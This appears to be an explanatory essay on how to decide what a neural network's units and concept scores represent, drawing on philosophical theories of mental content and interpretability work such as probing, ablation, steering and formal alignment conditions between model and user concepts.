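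The longer description always fits best because it covers everything that activates the unit. If the unit also fired for foxes at dusk, the best description would be "cat, car or fox at dusk". On a pure covariation account, then, the unit can never fire in error, because anything that activates it becomes part of what it means. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

An account of content that leaves no room for error is of little use for explaining a network, because people often want an explanation when the network has made a mistake. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines that BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suggests the model took "waltzes" for a verb. The suggestion makes sense only if some state in BERT stands for "verb" and can still occur in response to a noun.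 Similarly, a radiologist who overwrites a bone-spur score assumes the score was wrong about the spur.

Measuring more information doesn't help either. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image with a person without them. Their visual systems carry equally good information about where things are, but the wearer reaches to the wrong side, at least at first.

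Dretske's remedy was to let a state's content depend on the information it carries at the end of a learning period. If a network was trained only on images of animals, the unit carried information about cats, and its later response to a car is a mistake. But ordinary image networks are trained on both cats and cars, so under this remedy the unit's content is still "cat or car".

Jerry Fodor published another remedy in 1987, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Asymmetric Dependency Theory. Roughly, the unit means "cat" if cars activate it only because cats do, while cats would activate it even if cars didn't. Editing the network's weights can roughly test this. If the unit gets input from a fur detector and, separately, from a windscreen detector, cutting either connection leaves the other response intact, so neither response depends on the other and the theory doesn't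 favour "cat". If both responses come from a single pattern, such as two bright circles side by side, an edit that removes one response removes both, and the unit seems to mean the pattern rather than "cat" or "car". Fodor's condition would assign "cat" to a unit that detects cats and responds to cars only where they look like cats, but a polysemantic unit need not work that way.

### Training in the role of selection

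Teleological theories allow for error because they assign each state a function that it can fail to perform. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a state's content depends at least in part on functions, and proponents usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* gives the example of salivary glands, whose main function is to secrete saliva because that effect explains why selection preserved them. On this view, a mechanism that represents cats is one that selection preserved because it produced a certain signal when cats were around.

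A network has no ancestors, so training has to serve as the selection process, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that it can. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that reduces the network's error on its training examples. Unlike natural selection, it involves no population of competitors, but the weights still have their present values because of the effects of earlier values. That seems to be the part of natural selection that the theory requires.

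What the cat-and-car unit means then depends on its training history. In a network that learned to sort animals, the unit's firing raised the score for "cat", which reduced errors on photographs of cats. Its response to cars is a by-product that training never rewarded or punished, so the unit means "cat" and firing for a car is an error. In a network with labels for both cats and cars, the unit's firing might instead raise both scores, with other units determining which label wins. Training preserved both responses because both reduced errors, so the unit's function covers both and it means "cat or car". Unlike on the covariation account, firing for a fox would still be an error, because responding to foxes never helped the network classify images correctly.

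According to *teleological accounts of mental content*, a summary on the philosophy index PhilPapers, the main objection to such accounts is that functions are too indefinite to give a state a definite content. The classic example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its pond are mostly food. Selection might have preserved the frog's detector because it responds to dark specks or because it responds to food, and the frog's history fits both. Baker and colleagues note that the content of the frog's representation is still disputed, decades after neuroscientists found the cells involved. A network's training data, like a user's example pictures, can also fit more than one content.

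Harding adds two complications. Modern language models are trained in several stages with different objectives, so it may be unclear which stage fixes a state's function. Philosophers also disagree about whether a detector misrepresents anything when it works as it should but its environment is unusual. Some teleological theorists would usually deny that it does. They might therefore say that the animal network's unit does not misrepresent cars, since it is working as it always has and only the photograph is unusual.

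### The role a state plays

For Räz, a concept's links to other concepts are part of its meaning. According to conceptual role semantics, also known as inferential role semantics, meaning comes from such links. *Semantics, conceptual role* (Block, 1998) defines the meaning of a representation as its role in the agent's cognitive life, for example in perception, thought and decision-making. The theory extends the idea that a word's meaning is its use to symbols inside a computer or a brain, and it includes possible uses as well as actual ones.

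For the cat-and-car unit, this shifts attention to the later layers. If the unit's activity supports "tabby" and "pet" and counts against "lorry", it has much of the role of "cat", regardless of what activates it. A polysemantic unit is more likely to have a mixed role. It supports "cat" together with a fur unit and "car" together with a wheel unit, but alone it supports neither strongly. In that case the combination has a content, but the unit by itself means neither "cat" nor "car", much like the letters "ca" that begin both words.

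A state's role inside the network may not be enough to determine what it represents in the world. If a network sorts cats from dogs and its later layers treat the two detectors as exact mirror images, nothing in those layers indicates which detector is for cats. Block's definition avoids this problem by including perception, but the account then needs some of the causal facts again and a way to determine which causes count. If every connection contributes to a unit's content, retraining any later layer changes that content. If only some connections contribute, the theory needs a way to determine which. A state may also play a concept's role in some contexts but lack the concept's other connections. The philosopher Florian Boge calls such a state a functional concept proxy.

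### History and community

Externalists hold that content depends partly on facts outside the system. In Saul Kripke's account of names, somebody gives a name to a person or thing and other speakers pick it up, so a speaker can refer to Aristotle while knowing hardly anything about him. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue that theories of this type suit AI systems once philosophers remove the features that fit only human speakers.

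In Cappelen and Dever's main example, which is fictional, Lucie applies for a mortgage, and a neural network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550. She wants to know what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank explains that the programmers trained the network on millions of old cases, each with a score from a human credit assessor. With other training data, the same initial program might have learned to predict people's political affiliation or favourite films. Cappelen and Dever start from the idea that the output is about credit risk because of this history. The assessors were already judging creditworthiness, and training connected the network's output to their judgments.

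The same reasoning works well for the output labelled "cat" in an image classifier. People applied the word to cats when they labelled the training photographs, so the output means "cat", and giving this label to a car is an error even if the network does so with most cars. The reasoning is harder to apply to hidden units. Lucie points to a neuron in the middle of SmartCredit whose output begins with 13,483 and asks what this number means, and the bank replies that it means nothing by itself. Nobody attached a word to that neuron or to the cat-and-car unit. An externalist could agree with the bank and say that the cat-and-car unit means neither "cat" nor "car", or could look for some other historical link between the unit and the things in the training photographs, which leads back towards the functional account.

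The content of a score is easier to identify in a concept bottleneck model because people attach a word to every score. But history and function can still give a score different contents. In their bird data, Koh and colleagues labelled every crow as black-winged if annotators had labelled most crows that way. If the annotators' word fixes the content, the score means "black wings", and a high score for a white-winged crow is wrong. If training fixes the content, the score's function is to be high for every bird of a species whose members mostly have black wings, so a high score for the white-winged crow is correct. A user who reads "black wings" in an explanation would presumably take it to mean that the bird itself has black wings.

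### Criteria for networks

Researchers can make some progress without choosing among these theories. Harding takes conditions that many philosophers accept and turns them into criteria that experiments can check. She divides a system into an upstream part, which converts an input $s$ into an activation vector $h(s)$, and a downstream part, which converts that vector into an output. $D$ is a task, meaning a set of inputs with a measure of how good the outputs are, and $h(D)$ is the pattern of activations across all those inputs. The pattern represents a property $Z$ if it meets three criteria:

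- Information: $h(D)$ bears information about $Z$.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform the task $D$.
- Misrepresentation: $h(s)$ could, at least in principle, misrepresent $Z$ for some input $s$ in $D$.

Harding regards these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions. Her account of error relies on the downstream part. Roughly, a state is incorrect if it leads the later layers to process an input as though it had a property it lacks. The cat-and-car unit's state is therefore incorrect if it makes the later layers treat a car as a cat, but not if they treat the car as a car, even though the unit's activity is the same in both cases.

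In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) counts a state as representing a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. His conditions do not include misrepresentation. He disputes the idea that accurate representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. A driver with an accurate map of Toronto will reliably get lost if she holds it the wrong way round, while a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do well if she stays on them.

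Yetman's examples show that accuracy alone doesn't explain success, but not that an account of content can leave out error. The map of the highways is a counterexample only because it is wrong about the other streets. His four conditions also don't settle what the cat-and-car unit represents, since it might meet all of them for "cat", for "car" and for "cat or car" at once. Yetman says that he leaves open how a state gets its content, and the shorter list may be enough for his purpose, which is to establish that language models have representations at all. Labeling a state with a word also requires something like Harding's third criterion.

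Baker and colleagues sort existing notions of representation into three levels. On the lowest level, any state that carries information about something represents it. On the middle level, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals, or in a format the system could use, or both. The retina, for example, carries information about which objects are in view, but the brain has to process that information heavily before a simple decoder could read it. On the highest level, the system must actually use the state. They don't rank the levels by correctness, because each suits a different kind of research.

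Baker and colleagues also discuss a case similar to the cat-and-car unit, in which people see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose that a brain area known for responding to faces responds to outlets in the same way. On the lowest level, the area represents "face or face-like object", so its response to an outlet is correct. On the middle level, a researcher can assume that the area's task is to identify other people, in which case its response misrepresents the outlet. This conclusion depends entirely on the assumed task, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this level offers no way to settle disputes about what the task is. A network's task is easier to identify than a brain area's because the network's designers write down the training objective. But if a network must label both cats and cars, the objective gives no reason to prefer "cat" as the unit's content.

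### Fodor's conditions as unit tests

In 1998, Fodor set out five conditions that he thought any theory of human concepts must satisfy. Concepts are mental particulars that act as causes and effects. They apply to things in the world. They are parts of thoughts and of other concepts, so "grey car" gets its content from "grey" and "car". People learn many of them. They are public, meaning two people can have the same concept. These conditions are stricter than Harding's criteria, especially in requiring concepts to combine.

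Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned most of these conditions into tests modelled on small software checks. They left out learning, which is hardly in dispute for networks. They generated images of 18 classes with invented names, each combining one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge. A "dax", for instance, was a horizontal row of smooth-edged ovals. They examined five image networks, three of them pretrained on other data, and used linear probes to detect the simple concepts and to predict the class. They removed concepts with iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly finds a direction that separates the examples of a concept and removes the component of the activations along that direction.

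The tests for grounding, reuse and modularity went fairly well:

- Changing only the shape, layout or edge in an image should change the predicted class accordingly. The networks got about 98% of these images right. When 99% of each class had the same colour in training, the pretrained networks still reached about 75% on images without that pattern, against 5.6% for guessing.
- A probe that learned "vertical" from some classes should recognise it in others. Accuracy on unseen classes was around 75% when the probe had seen "vertical" in only one class, and higher when it had seen more.
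- Removing "vertical" should leave "oval" intact. It largely did, though less reliably when the probes had seen few classes.

In the causal test, removing layout should have left the networks unable to distinguish classes that differ only in layout, but all five still distinguished them far more often than chance. Removing more directions lowered accuracy for every concept, not just layout.

This result is weaker evidence against concepts in networks than it may seem, because the failure could lie in the method of removal, as Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge. Their main results come from removing only one direction, so the class predictor could have relied on another direction that carried the same information. Williams and colleagues also report Harding's objection that nullspace projection can't separate the content a researcher has in mind from other contents that might be confounded with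 it. The networks may also have represented "dax" as a single whole by the last layer, without using "oval" there. Lovering and Pavlick looked for the parts in earlier layers and found mixed evidence. Simple concepts became detectable before whole classes, but until the final layer, mistakes about the parts hardly predicted which images a network would misclassify.

Later work on the board game Othello supplied better causal evidence. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without describing the rules or the board. It made legal moves 99.99% of the time. When they removed a quarter of the game tree from the training data, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, so it can't simply have memorised the games. Their probes read the state of each square from the activations with an error rate of 1.7%, but these probes had to be nonlinear. The following year, Nanda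 and colleagues found that a linear probe also worked if it classified the pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white". They then added a vector to the activations to flip a single square from "yours" to "mine", and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

The choice between "black" and "mine" is a small example of how research can settle a question of content. Whose turn it is determines whether the two descriptions agree, so a sufficiently complex probe can recover either from the other. The format of the information and the effects of the edits both support "mine". But the model's use of this information varies with the situation. Late in a game, when almost any empty square is a legal move, the model often computes its next move before it has computed the state of the board.

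Templeton and colleagues obtained similar effects in a commercial language model. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge direction to ten times its original value, the model mentioned the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have and identified itself as the bridge. When they set a direction for brain science high, its answer for the most interesting science changed from physics to neuroscience. Yetman thinks these directions meet all four of his conditions. These results don't show that the states combine as Fodor required, so his condition on constituents remains the hardest to establish.

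### Concepts without a unit of their own

The Othello and Claude results concern directions across many neurons, which fits an argument by Freiesleben. He accepts that networks perform well and probably learn some human concepts, but he doubts that they store these concepts in single units. His evidence that networks learn human concepts includes transfer learning, in which developers reuse part of a trained network for a new task. This would hardly work if the network had learned only quirks of its first dataset. He thinks networks also learn concepts that people don't use, because a change to a picture that no person would notice can make a network mistake a panda for a gibbon.

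He defines a part of a model as representing a concept if it activates together with instances of the concept, and if removing or manipulating it takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction. He finds the evidence from network dissection weak for both conditions. Even Bau and colleagues' best example units overlap with the labelled regions by at most 30%, and only about a quarter of the labelled concepts match any unit. One network had as many as 37 units for "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units lowered accuracy on the affected classes by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Other researchers discouraged units from specialising in particular classes during training, and this could even improve performance.

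Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make little difference, but that doesn't follow from the small average effect. If many units carry the same information, removing one may do little because the others make up for it, while removing all of them could do a lot of damage. That result would still support his wider point, since the concept would then belong to the group, not to any single unit. His argument doesn't count against directions, and his two conditions apply to any part of a model. For the cat-and-car unit, his argument makes "neither" more plausible, because the network may represent cats and cars in patterns that both include this unit.

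### What a probe, an ablation and a steering test can establish

A successful probe shows that a state carries information about a concept. If the probe is simple, later layers could plausibly use that information. Yetman compares this to a treasure hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult surely can too, but an adult may succeed where a child fails. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) warns that the implications of a successful probe are also less obvious than they seem. Levinstein and Herrmann, for example, found probes that separated true from false statements in a language model with accuracies between 72% and 97%. On negated versions of the same statements, accuracy fell sharply, and some probes did worse than chance. The probes had probably picked up something that correlated with truth in the original statements.

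Ablation means removing a state, or the information in it, to see what the model can no longer do. If only the behaviour related to the concept suffers, this is good evidence that the model uses the state for that concept. If nothing changes, the state may still have played a part, because another state could have produced the same result. If too much changes, the state may carry several contents. Harding's control condition guards against this by requiring that probes for other properties give roughly the same predictions after the intervention as before.

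Steering sets a state to a chosen value, or adds a vector to it, and can test a more detailed prediction about what the model will do. It can also test whether a wrong state caused a mistake. If it did, correcting the state should correct the output. However, an effect at ten times the original activation shows that a state can change the output, but the model may not rely on that state at ordinary levels. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists other common assumptions in this work, including that a concept has a linear direction in a single layer and that this direction stays the same across contexts. A concept may also have more than one representation, so steering one of them could have little effect.

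| What a researcher wants to establish | Probe | Ablation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state carries information about the concept | Yes, if it also works on new kinds of input | Indirectly | Indirectly |
| Later layers could use the information | Plausible, if the probe is simple | Yes, if the effect is specific | Yes, if the effect fits the concept |
| The model normally uses it | No | Yes, if the effect is specific | Only if ordinary activation levels are enough |
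| The state can be wrong | No, since the probe itself may be wrong | No | Yes, if correcting the state corrects the output |
| The content is this concept and not a rival | Only for rivals that the test inputs separate | Only for rivals that predict a different loss | Only for rivals that predict a different change |

In a network that labels both cats and cars, all three tests could succeed for the cat-and-car unit without showing what the unit means. A probe would detect "cat or car" better than "cat", removing the unit might impair both labels, and steering it upwards might raise both scores. To learn more, a researcher would have to activate the unit together with its neighbours and see whether the combinations behave like "cat" and "car", or search the training record for which of the unit's responses reduced the network's errors.

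## When a model and its user mean the same thing by a concept

Even when researchers have settled what a unit stands for, a user may take its name in a different sense or not understand it at all. A doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" in an explanation that her patient couldn't follow. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) use this example in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* to argue that a concept is interpretable only to a particular person. They treat an explanation as communication between a model and that person. It can succeed if she can attach a name from her own vocabulary to one of the model's variables without changing what the name means. Researchers can check this by comparing changes in the model's score with changes in her own judgement, without choosing between the theories of content.

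### The game with the knobs

A model converts an input into variables $M_1, \ldots, M_k$, and a person describes the same input with her own concepts, such as colour and shape. Her concepts need not match the factors $G_1, \ldots, G_n$ that produced the input. For example, most people can see that an apple is red, but few know the biology that makes it look ripe. Marconato and colleagues start with a simple case, in which some of these factors are also her concepts and each factor can change without affecting the others.

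Now give her a knob for each of her concepts and a display of the model's variables. She turns the knob for size, and the object in the picture grows while its colour and shape stay the same. If she can tell which number on the display responds, and can follow how it responds, she writes "size" next to it. Formally, each variable that is supposed to have a name must take the form

$$M_j = \mu_j\big(G_{\pi(j)}, N_j\big)$$

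Here $\pi(j)$ picks out the concept that goes with variable $j$, the function $\mu_j$ turns the value of that concept into a score, and $N_j$ is independent random noise. Marconato and colleagues add two conditions:

- D1: As long as $G_{\pi(j)}$ stays fixed, $M_j$ stays the same, whatever happens to the other factors. Every concept of hers also has at least one variable.
- D2: As $G_{\pi(j)}$ rises, the average of $M_j$ over the noise either always rises or always falls.

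Two variables in a model may represent the same concept. For example, a model could store the same temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the user would give both variables the same name.

The game distinguishes concepts that a set of pictures can confuse. In the two-neuron example, turning either the stripes knob or the contrast knob raises the score along the vector trained on zebras and fog by the same amount. The score violates D1, and neither name fits it. A score that depended on contrast alone would satisfy D1, but the user would label it "high-contrast".

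However, nobody has such knobs for photographs. In practice, as Marconato and colleagues note, people collect or construct annotated inputs and look for matches between the annotations and the model's variables. The game therefore describes what a good set of examples would have to establish, and only someone who generates the pictures comes close to playing it. The game is also much easier when the model already satisfies the conditions, because one turn of each knob is then enough, so ten concepts take ten turns. If a model mixes ten yes-or-no concepts together, matching its variables to the concepts could take as many as $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ annotated examples.

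### Why disentanglement falls short

Machine-learning researchers have long hoped that disentangled variables, each of which depends on at most one underlying factor, would also be interpretable. Marconato and colleagues prove that D1 is exactly this property. They use a measure of how far the other knobs can move a score while one knob stays fixed:

$$\mathbb{E}_{g_i}\Big[\max_{g_{-i}}\, d\big(p(M_j \mid do(G_i = g_i)),\; p(M_j \mid do(G_i = g_i, G_{-i} = g_{-i}))\big)\Big]$$

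Here $do(\cdot)$ means setting a factor directly, $g_{-i}$ is a setting of all the factors other than $G_i$, and $d$ is the difference between two probability distributions. D1 holds if, for every $M_j$, some factor $G_i$ makes this quantity zero.

A scrambled scale of sizes shows what D1 leaves out. Suppose objects come in five sizes and the model scores them like this:

| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
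|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The score depends only on size, so it is perfectly disentangled. It also determines the size exactly, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 1 on the information measures described earlier. But a user who enlarges the object one step at a time sees the score go up, down, up and down again. Without the table, she can't tell what a score of 4 means or how the score would change if the object were slightly larger. There are 120 ways to assign these five scores to the five sizes. D1 allows all of them, while D2 allows only the rising order and the falling one. Marconato and colleagues mention a worse version that shuffles a continuous line, for which nobody could write out a table.

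D2 is a weaker requirement for other concepts. A yes-or-no concept such as "striped" has only two values, so D2 requires only that their averages differ, since any two different averages either rise or fall. D2 also applies to averages rather than individual inputs. Suppose a score equals the object's size plus noise with a standard deviation of five size steps. The average rises with size, so D2 holds, but the larger of two objects one step apart gets the higher score only 56% of the time. A user could name that variable correctly after many turns of the knob and still learn very little from any single explanation that mentions it.

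D2 is also hard to measure. Marconato and colleagues suggest, as one option, moving a knob between many pairs of settings and computing a rank correlation between how far the knob moved and how far the score moved. This correlation is −0.56 for the scrambled sizes and 1 for sizes in rising or falling order with equal steps. But it would be only 0.71 if the scores for the five sizes were 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, even though these scores never fall. A low value can therefore mean that the scale is curved, which D2 permits.

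### Concepts that mix and concepts that affect each other

A user may describe an object's position by how far across and up the picture it is, while a model represents the same position by a distance from the corner and an angle. An object 3 units across and 4 units up is at distance 5 and an angle of about 53 degrees. Both of the model's numbers depend on both of the user's, which violates D1, yet anyone who knows polar coordinates can convert between the two. Marconato and colleagues therefore extend their definition to blocks. A block of the model's variables may mix concepts within one block of the user's concepts, but not concepts from different blocks. This also covers a category such as shape when the model spreads it over several yes-or-no variables.

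Within blocks, two other requirements replace that of a rising or falling score. The user's concepts must be recoverable from the averages of the model's variables. The conversion must also be "simulatable", meaning simple enough for the user to work through, because a perfectly reversible conversion can still be too complicated for anyone to follow.

Simulatability has no formal definition here because it depends on what a person knows and how much she can keep in mind. Marconato and colleagues would assess it with user studies. The scrambled size scale is reversible, so only the simulatability requirement could rule it out as aligned. But a user with the table in front of her could easily follow the scale, so whether it counts as aligned depends on whether she has the table.

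In the most general case, the concepts also affect each other. If a user heats a piece of metal, its colour changes too, and this connection is part of what she means by the words. She would not call a variable "temperature" if heating the metal changed that variable but not the model's colour variable. Marconato and colleagues prove that alignment between blocks is enough to preserve such connections. Heating the metal then changes both the temperature and colour variables, while painting it changes only the colour variable.

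Suppose a bottleneck model scores the temperature and colour of a piece of metal, computing each score separately from the image. If a user raises the temperature score by hand instead of heating the metal, the colour score stays the same, although she understands the two to change together. Marconato and colleagues give an example in which this mismatch occurs even though the model's variables are aligned with the user's concepts. Ruling it out requires causal abstraction, which means that an edit to the model has the same consequences as the corresponding change to the user's concepts.

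### Translating before or after inferring

Another approach starts from whether a user can predict what a system will do. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Donald Duck, who is cold and has lost the manual for his thermostat. The thermostat has a wheel with eight positions and a numeric display. At position 1, the display reads 3. He turns the wheel to 6, and later the display reads 1 and he is sweating. He concludes that higher positions mean more heat and lower readings. At position 4, the display reads 2 and he is comfortable.

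Donald can now reach the same conclusion in two ways. He can let the thermostat run and translate the reading into comfort, or he can translate the wheel position into heat and work out for himself whether he will be comfortable. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, turn this into a definition called inference equivariance. Let $m$ be the model, $h$ the user's own inference, and $\tau$ a translation from the model's terms into the user's. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input $x$,

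$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x))$$

In their example, a model receives two yes-or-no features of a digit, "one" and "red", and outputs whether the digit is even. For a black zero, both features are 0 and the model outputs 1, which translates as "even". A user who starts by translating the features learns that the digit is neither a one nor red. If the only digits are zeros and ones, she also concludes that it is even.

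The equation may hold for some inputs and fail for others, so interpretability comes in degrees. Donald might understand only wheel positions 3 and 4. Checking the equation for every possible input is also impossible. Even a 10-by-10 image with black-or-white pixels has $2^{100}$ possible versions, or about $10^{30}$. The paper says this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. That number is actually far larger, but $10^{30}$ cases are still too many to check. Even if the equation holds for every training example, it may fail for new ones. Barbiero and colleagues therefore move the check from pixels to a much smaller set of concepts.

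Inference equivariance, as a test of shared meaning, can fail a user who means the same thing as the model and pass one who doesn't. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose output is likely to be 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A student who can think only in weighted sums may understand both inputs perfectly and still fail the test, because no weighted sum is high for either input alone and low for both together. A researcher who can add a correction for the case where both inputs are 1 predicts the model well.

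With the same model, a user can also succeed for the wrong reasons. If she reads both inputs backwards, taking each "yes" for a "no", she still predicts every output correctly, because exactly one input is "yes" whenever exactly one is "no". Yet she has misunderstood both concepts. An even simpler way to satisfy the equation is to translate every output as "yes" and always predict "yes". Barbiero and colleagues call the ability to predict outputs "essential (but not enough)", partly because some translations are unsound.

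To determine which translations are sound, they define a concept as a set of sentences paired with a set of objects. The first set contains every sentence that is true of all the objects, and the second contains every object that all the sentences are true of. A sound translation replaces a sentence with another that is true of the same objects. For instance, "red" can be translated into Latin as "rubrum" but not as "unum" ("one"), because some red things are not ones.

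This rules out the backwards reading and the translation of everything as "yes". But it equates a word's meaning with its extension, the set of things the word applies to. "Creature with a heart" therefore translates soundly into "creature with a kidney", and "striped" into "high-contrast" if the only objects are zebras and foggy mornings.

### Moving in the same direction

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) compare individual concepts. They derive their requirements from "symmetries", properties that stay the same while something else changes. One symmetry concerns whether the prediction depends on the concepts at all. Another, Symmetry I, concerns what the concepts mean. They argue that an apple's size score of 1.3 means nothing in isolation, but if the score goes up whenever somebody enlarges the apple, that is evidence that it stands for size.

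Let $c_w^{h}(z)$ be the user's score for the word $w$ on an input $z$, and let $c_w(z)$ be the model's. The meaning of $w$ for the user is the set of transformations that raise her score:

$$\mathfrak{G}_w^{h} = \{\, g : c_w^{h}(z) < c_w^{h}(g.z) \text{ for all } z \,\}$$

where $g.z$ is the input after the transformation. Symmetry I requires that every transformation in this set also raise the model's score:

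$$c_w(g.z) = \rho_g(c_w(z)) \quad \text{with } \rho_g(s) > s$$

The size of the rise doesn't matter, because units are a convention even among people.

The condition "for all $z$" often leaves the set empty. If some input already has the highest possible score, no transformation can raise that score, so none belongs to the set. Any model then satisfies Symmetry I, even one whose score is always zero. This happens with every yes-or-no concept that applies to at least one input, because a picture that counts as striped already has the top score. It also happens with "red", because no picture is redder than one in which every pixel is pure red. More generally, it happens with every concept applied to digital images of a fixed size, because there are only finitely many such images and at least one must have the top score.

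The constraint that Barbiero and colleagues use to train and measure models avoids this problem:

$$\mathbf{1}\big[\Delta c_w^{h} > 0\big] \cdot \gamma(\Delta c_w) = 0$$

Here $\Delta c_w^{h}$ and $\Delta c_w$ are the changes in the user's score and the model's score when $g$ turns $z$ into $g.z$, and $\gamma$ is a penalty that is zero only if the model's score rises. The constraint applies to one input and one transformation at a time, so the transformation no longer has to raise the score everywhere. Since some transformation turns any input into any other, the constraint over all inputs requires the model to score one input above another whenever the user does. This restricts the model for any concept on which the user scores at least two inputs differently. For "striped", every striped picture must score above every picture without stripes. Barbiero and colleagues describe the yes-or-no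 case this way. They present the constraint as equivalent to Symmetry I, but it is a better definition and not an equivalent one.

A smaller gap remains in training, because a continuous penalty that is zero for every rise in the score, however small, is also zero when the score stays the same. A constant score would therefore go unpenalized unless the penalty also applied to rises below some minimum size.

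The pairwise rule also disagrees with D1 and D2 about which scores are acceptable:

| Model's score | Satisfies D1 | Satisfies D1 and D2 | Satisfies the pairwise rule on all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, in scrambled order | yes | no | no |
| Size, falling as objects grow | yes | yes | no |
| Size, with a lot of noise | yes | yes | no |
| 1 if striped, plus 0.4 × contrast | no | no | yes |

A falling scale causes no trouble in the knobs game, because the user can learn its direction, as Donald did with his display. But it misleads someone who hasn't learned the direction and reads "size: high" in an explanation of a small object, which is an argument for the pairwise rule.

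The last row favours D1. If contrast runs from 0 to 1, a faint pinstripe scores about 1.0 and a black cat in snow about 0.4, so striped pictures always score higher than unstriped ones. But a zebra scores 1.4, and a user who takes it to be more striped than the pinstripe is mistaking contrast for stripedness. This is leakage, and Marconato and colleagues prove that it can't occur when scores are aligned in their sense. The pairwise rule leaves less room for leakage when the concept is finely graded, because even a small contribution from contrast would reverse the order of some pictures that the user ranks close together.

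### From transformations to labelled pairs

Users can rarely supply transformations, so Barbiero and colleagues use labelled pairs. If the user judges one apple in a dataset to be rounder than another, the rounder apple counts as a transformed version of the other. To build a score from such pairs, they subtract the model's vector for the lower-ranked object from its vector for the higher-ranked one, then look for a direction along which every difference raises the score by 1.

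The proof guarantees the right order only for the training pairs, so the direction again depends on the sample. If the user ranks a zebra above fog in the two-neuron layer, the difference is $(1,1)$ and the resulting direction is $(0.5, 0.5)$. The pinstripe and the black cat then tie at 0.5, as they did with TCAV. But a few comparisons can be enough once the user has thought of contrast as a rival concept. If she adds that the pinstripe is more striped than the cat, the new difference is $(1,-1)$, and the only direction that fits both comparisons is $(1,0)$, which represents only stripes.

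The proof also assumes that the differences are linearly independent, which fails once she compares all the pairs among three objects. If the second object scores 1 more than the first, and the third scores 1 more than the second, the third can't also score exactly 1 more than the first. The method then produces a compromise, typically with gaps of two thirds, two thirds and four thirds. The order is still correct in this small case, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

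Most bottleneck models are trained to match annotated scores, which is a different goal from ranking objects correctly. Barbiero and colleagues compared the two on artificial data. A network trained to match the scores had the lowest average error but reversed the most pairs. The score built from ordered pairs had the fewest reversals, despite a larger error. They conclude that average error is a poor measure of interpretability. Because the labels were random, the experiment shows that a model with lower error can reverse more pairs, but not how often this happens with real concepts. Counting reversals also has a weakness, because swapping two pictures that the user scored 0.50 and 0.51 counts as much as swapping two that she scored 0.1 and 0.9.

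### The concept "red" in three vision-language models

Label-free bottleneck models take their concept scores from vision-language models, so it matters whether the vision-language models rank pictures as people would. Barbiero and colleagues tested this with the concept "red". They made copies of an image of a handwritten digit, each with more red than the last. They used CLIP to measure how similar each copy was to the text "red". They also showed Moondream2 and Qwen2 pairs of copies side by side, asked which was redder, and took the majority of three answers.

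The three models disagreed with each other in most cases, and all of them departed considerably from the true order. Moondream2's and Qwen2's answers could also depend on which copy was on the left. No single score for redness could produce such answers, so these two models have no such score to check against true redness. CLIP gives each copy one number, so its order is at least consistent.

The test covers only one digit and one colour, and the true order is set by the amount of red in the pixels rather than by human judgement. The two probably agree for such a simple concept, which makes the failures more worrying for concepts like "bone spur". But the effect of left and right position suggests that some of the failures come from how the models compare two pictures, and may have little to do with how well they recognise red.

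A second experiment supports this. Barbiero and colleagues generated prototype images with increasing amounts of red and sorted them. They ran these through Moondream2's image encoder, which turns pictures into vectors, and matched each test image to the prototype with the most similar vector. Ranking the test images by their prototypes reproduced the true order perfectly, with no further training. Evidently, the encoder's vectors contain the information, and Moondream2 loses it somewhere between the encoder and the answer.

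Barbiero and colleagues describe this as fixing the concept, which seems too strong because the order comes from whoever sorted the prototypes. If that person had scrambled them, the same procedure would have reproduced the scrambled order. The procedure also bypasses the part of Moondream2 that answers questions, so those answers remain as unreliable as before. Because the copies differed only in how red they were, the experiment doesn't test D1. With a different digit or a busy background, the nearest prototype might resemble the picture in some way other than redness.

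### Aligned with whom

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero and colleagues argue that a mathematical definition of interpretability can be general and still include the user as one of its terms. They are replying to researchers who consider interpretability too subjective for a general definition. Under such a definition, the same score can be aligned for one user and misaligned for another. For example, the "black wings" score from the bird data is aligned only for a user who takes it to describe the species.

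The people who annotate the data are rarely the people who read the explanations. Marconato and colleagues warn that annotations from online collections or language models may mix several meanings of a word, and may lack a concept that the user needs. One remedy they propose is to train on general annotations first and then adjust the model with a few from the user. Small differences in meaning do little harm, and the user and the model need to agree only on concepts that come up in use. For example, a user of a model that sorts ripe apples from unripe ones has to share its concept of red, but not of blue.

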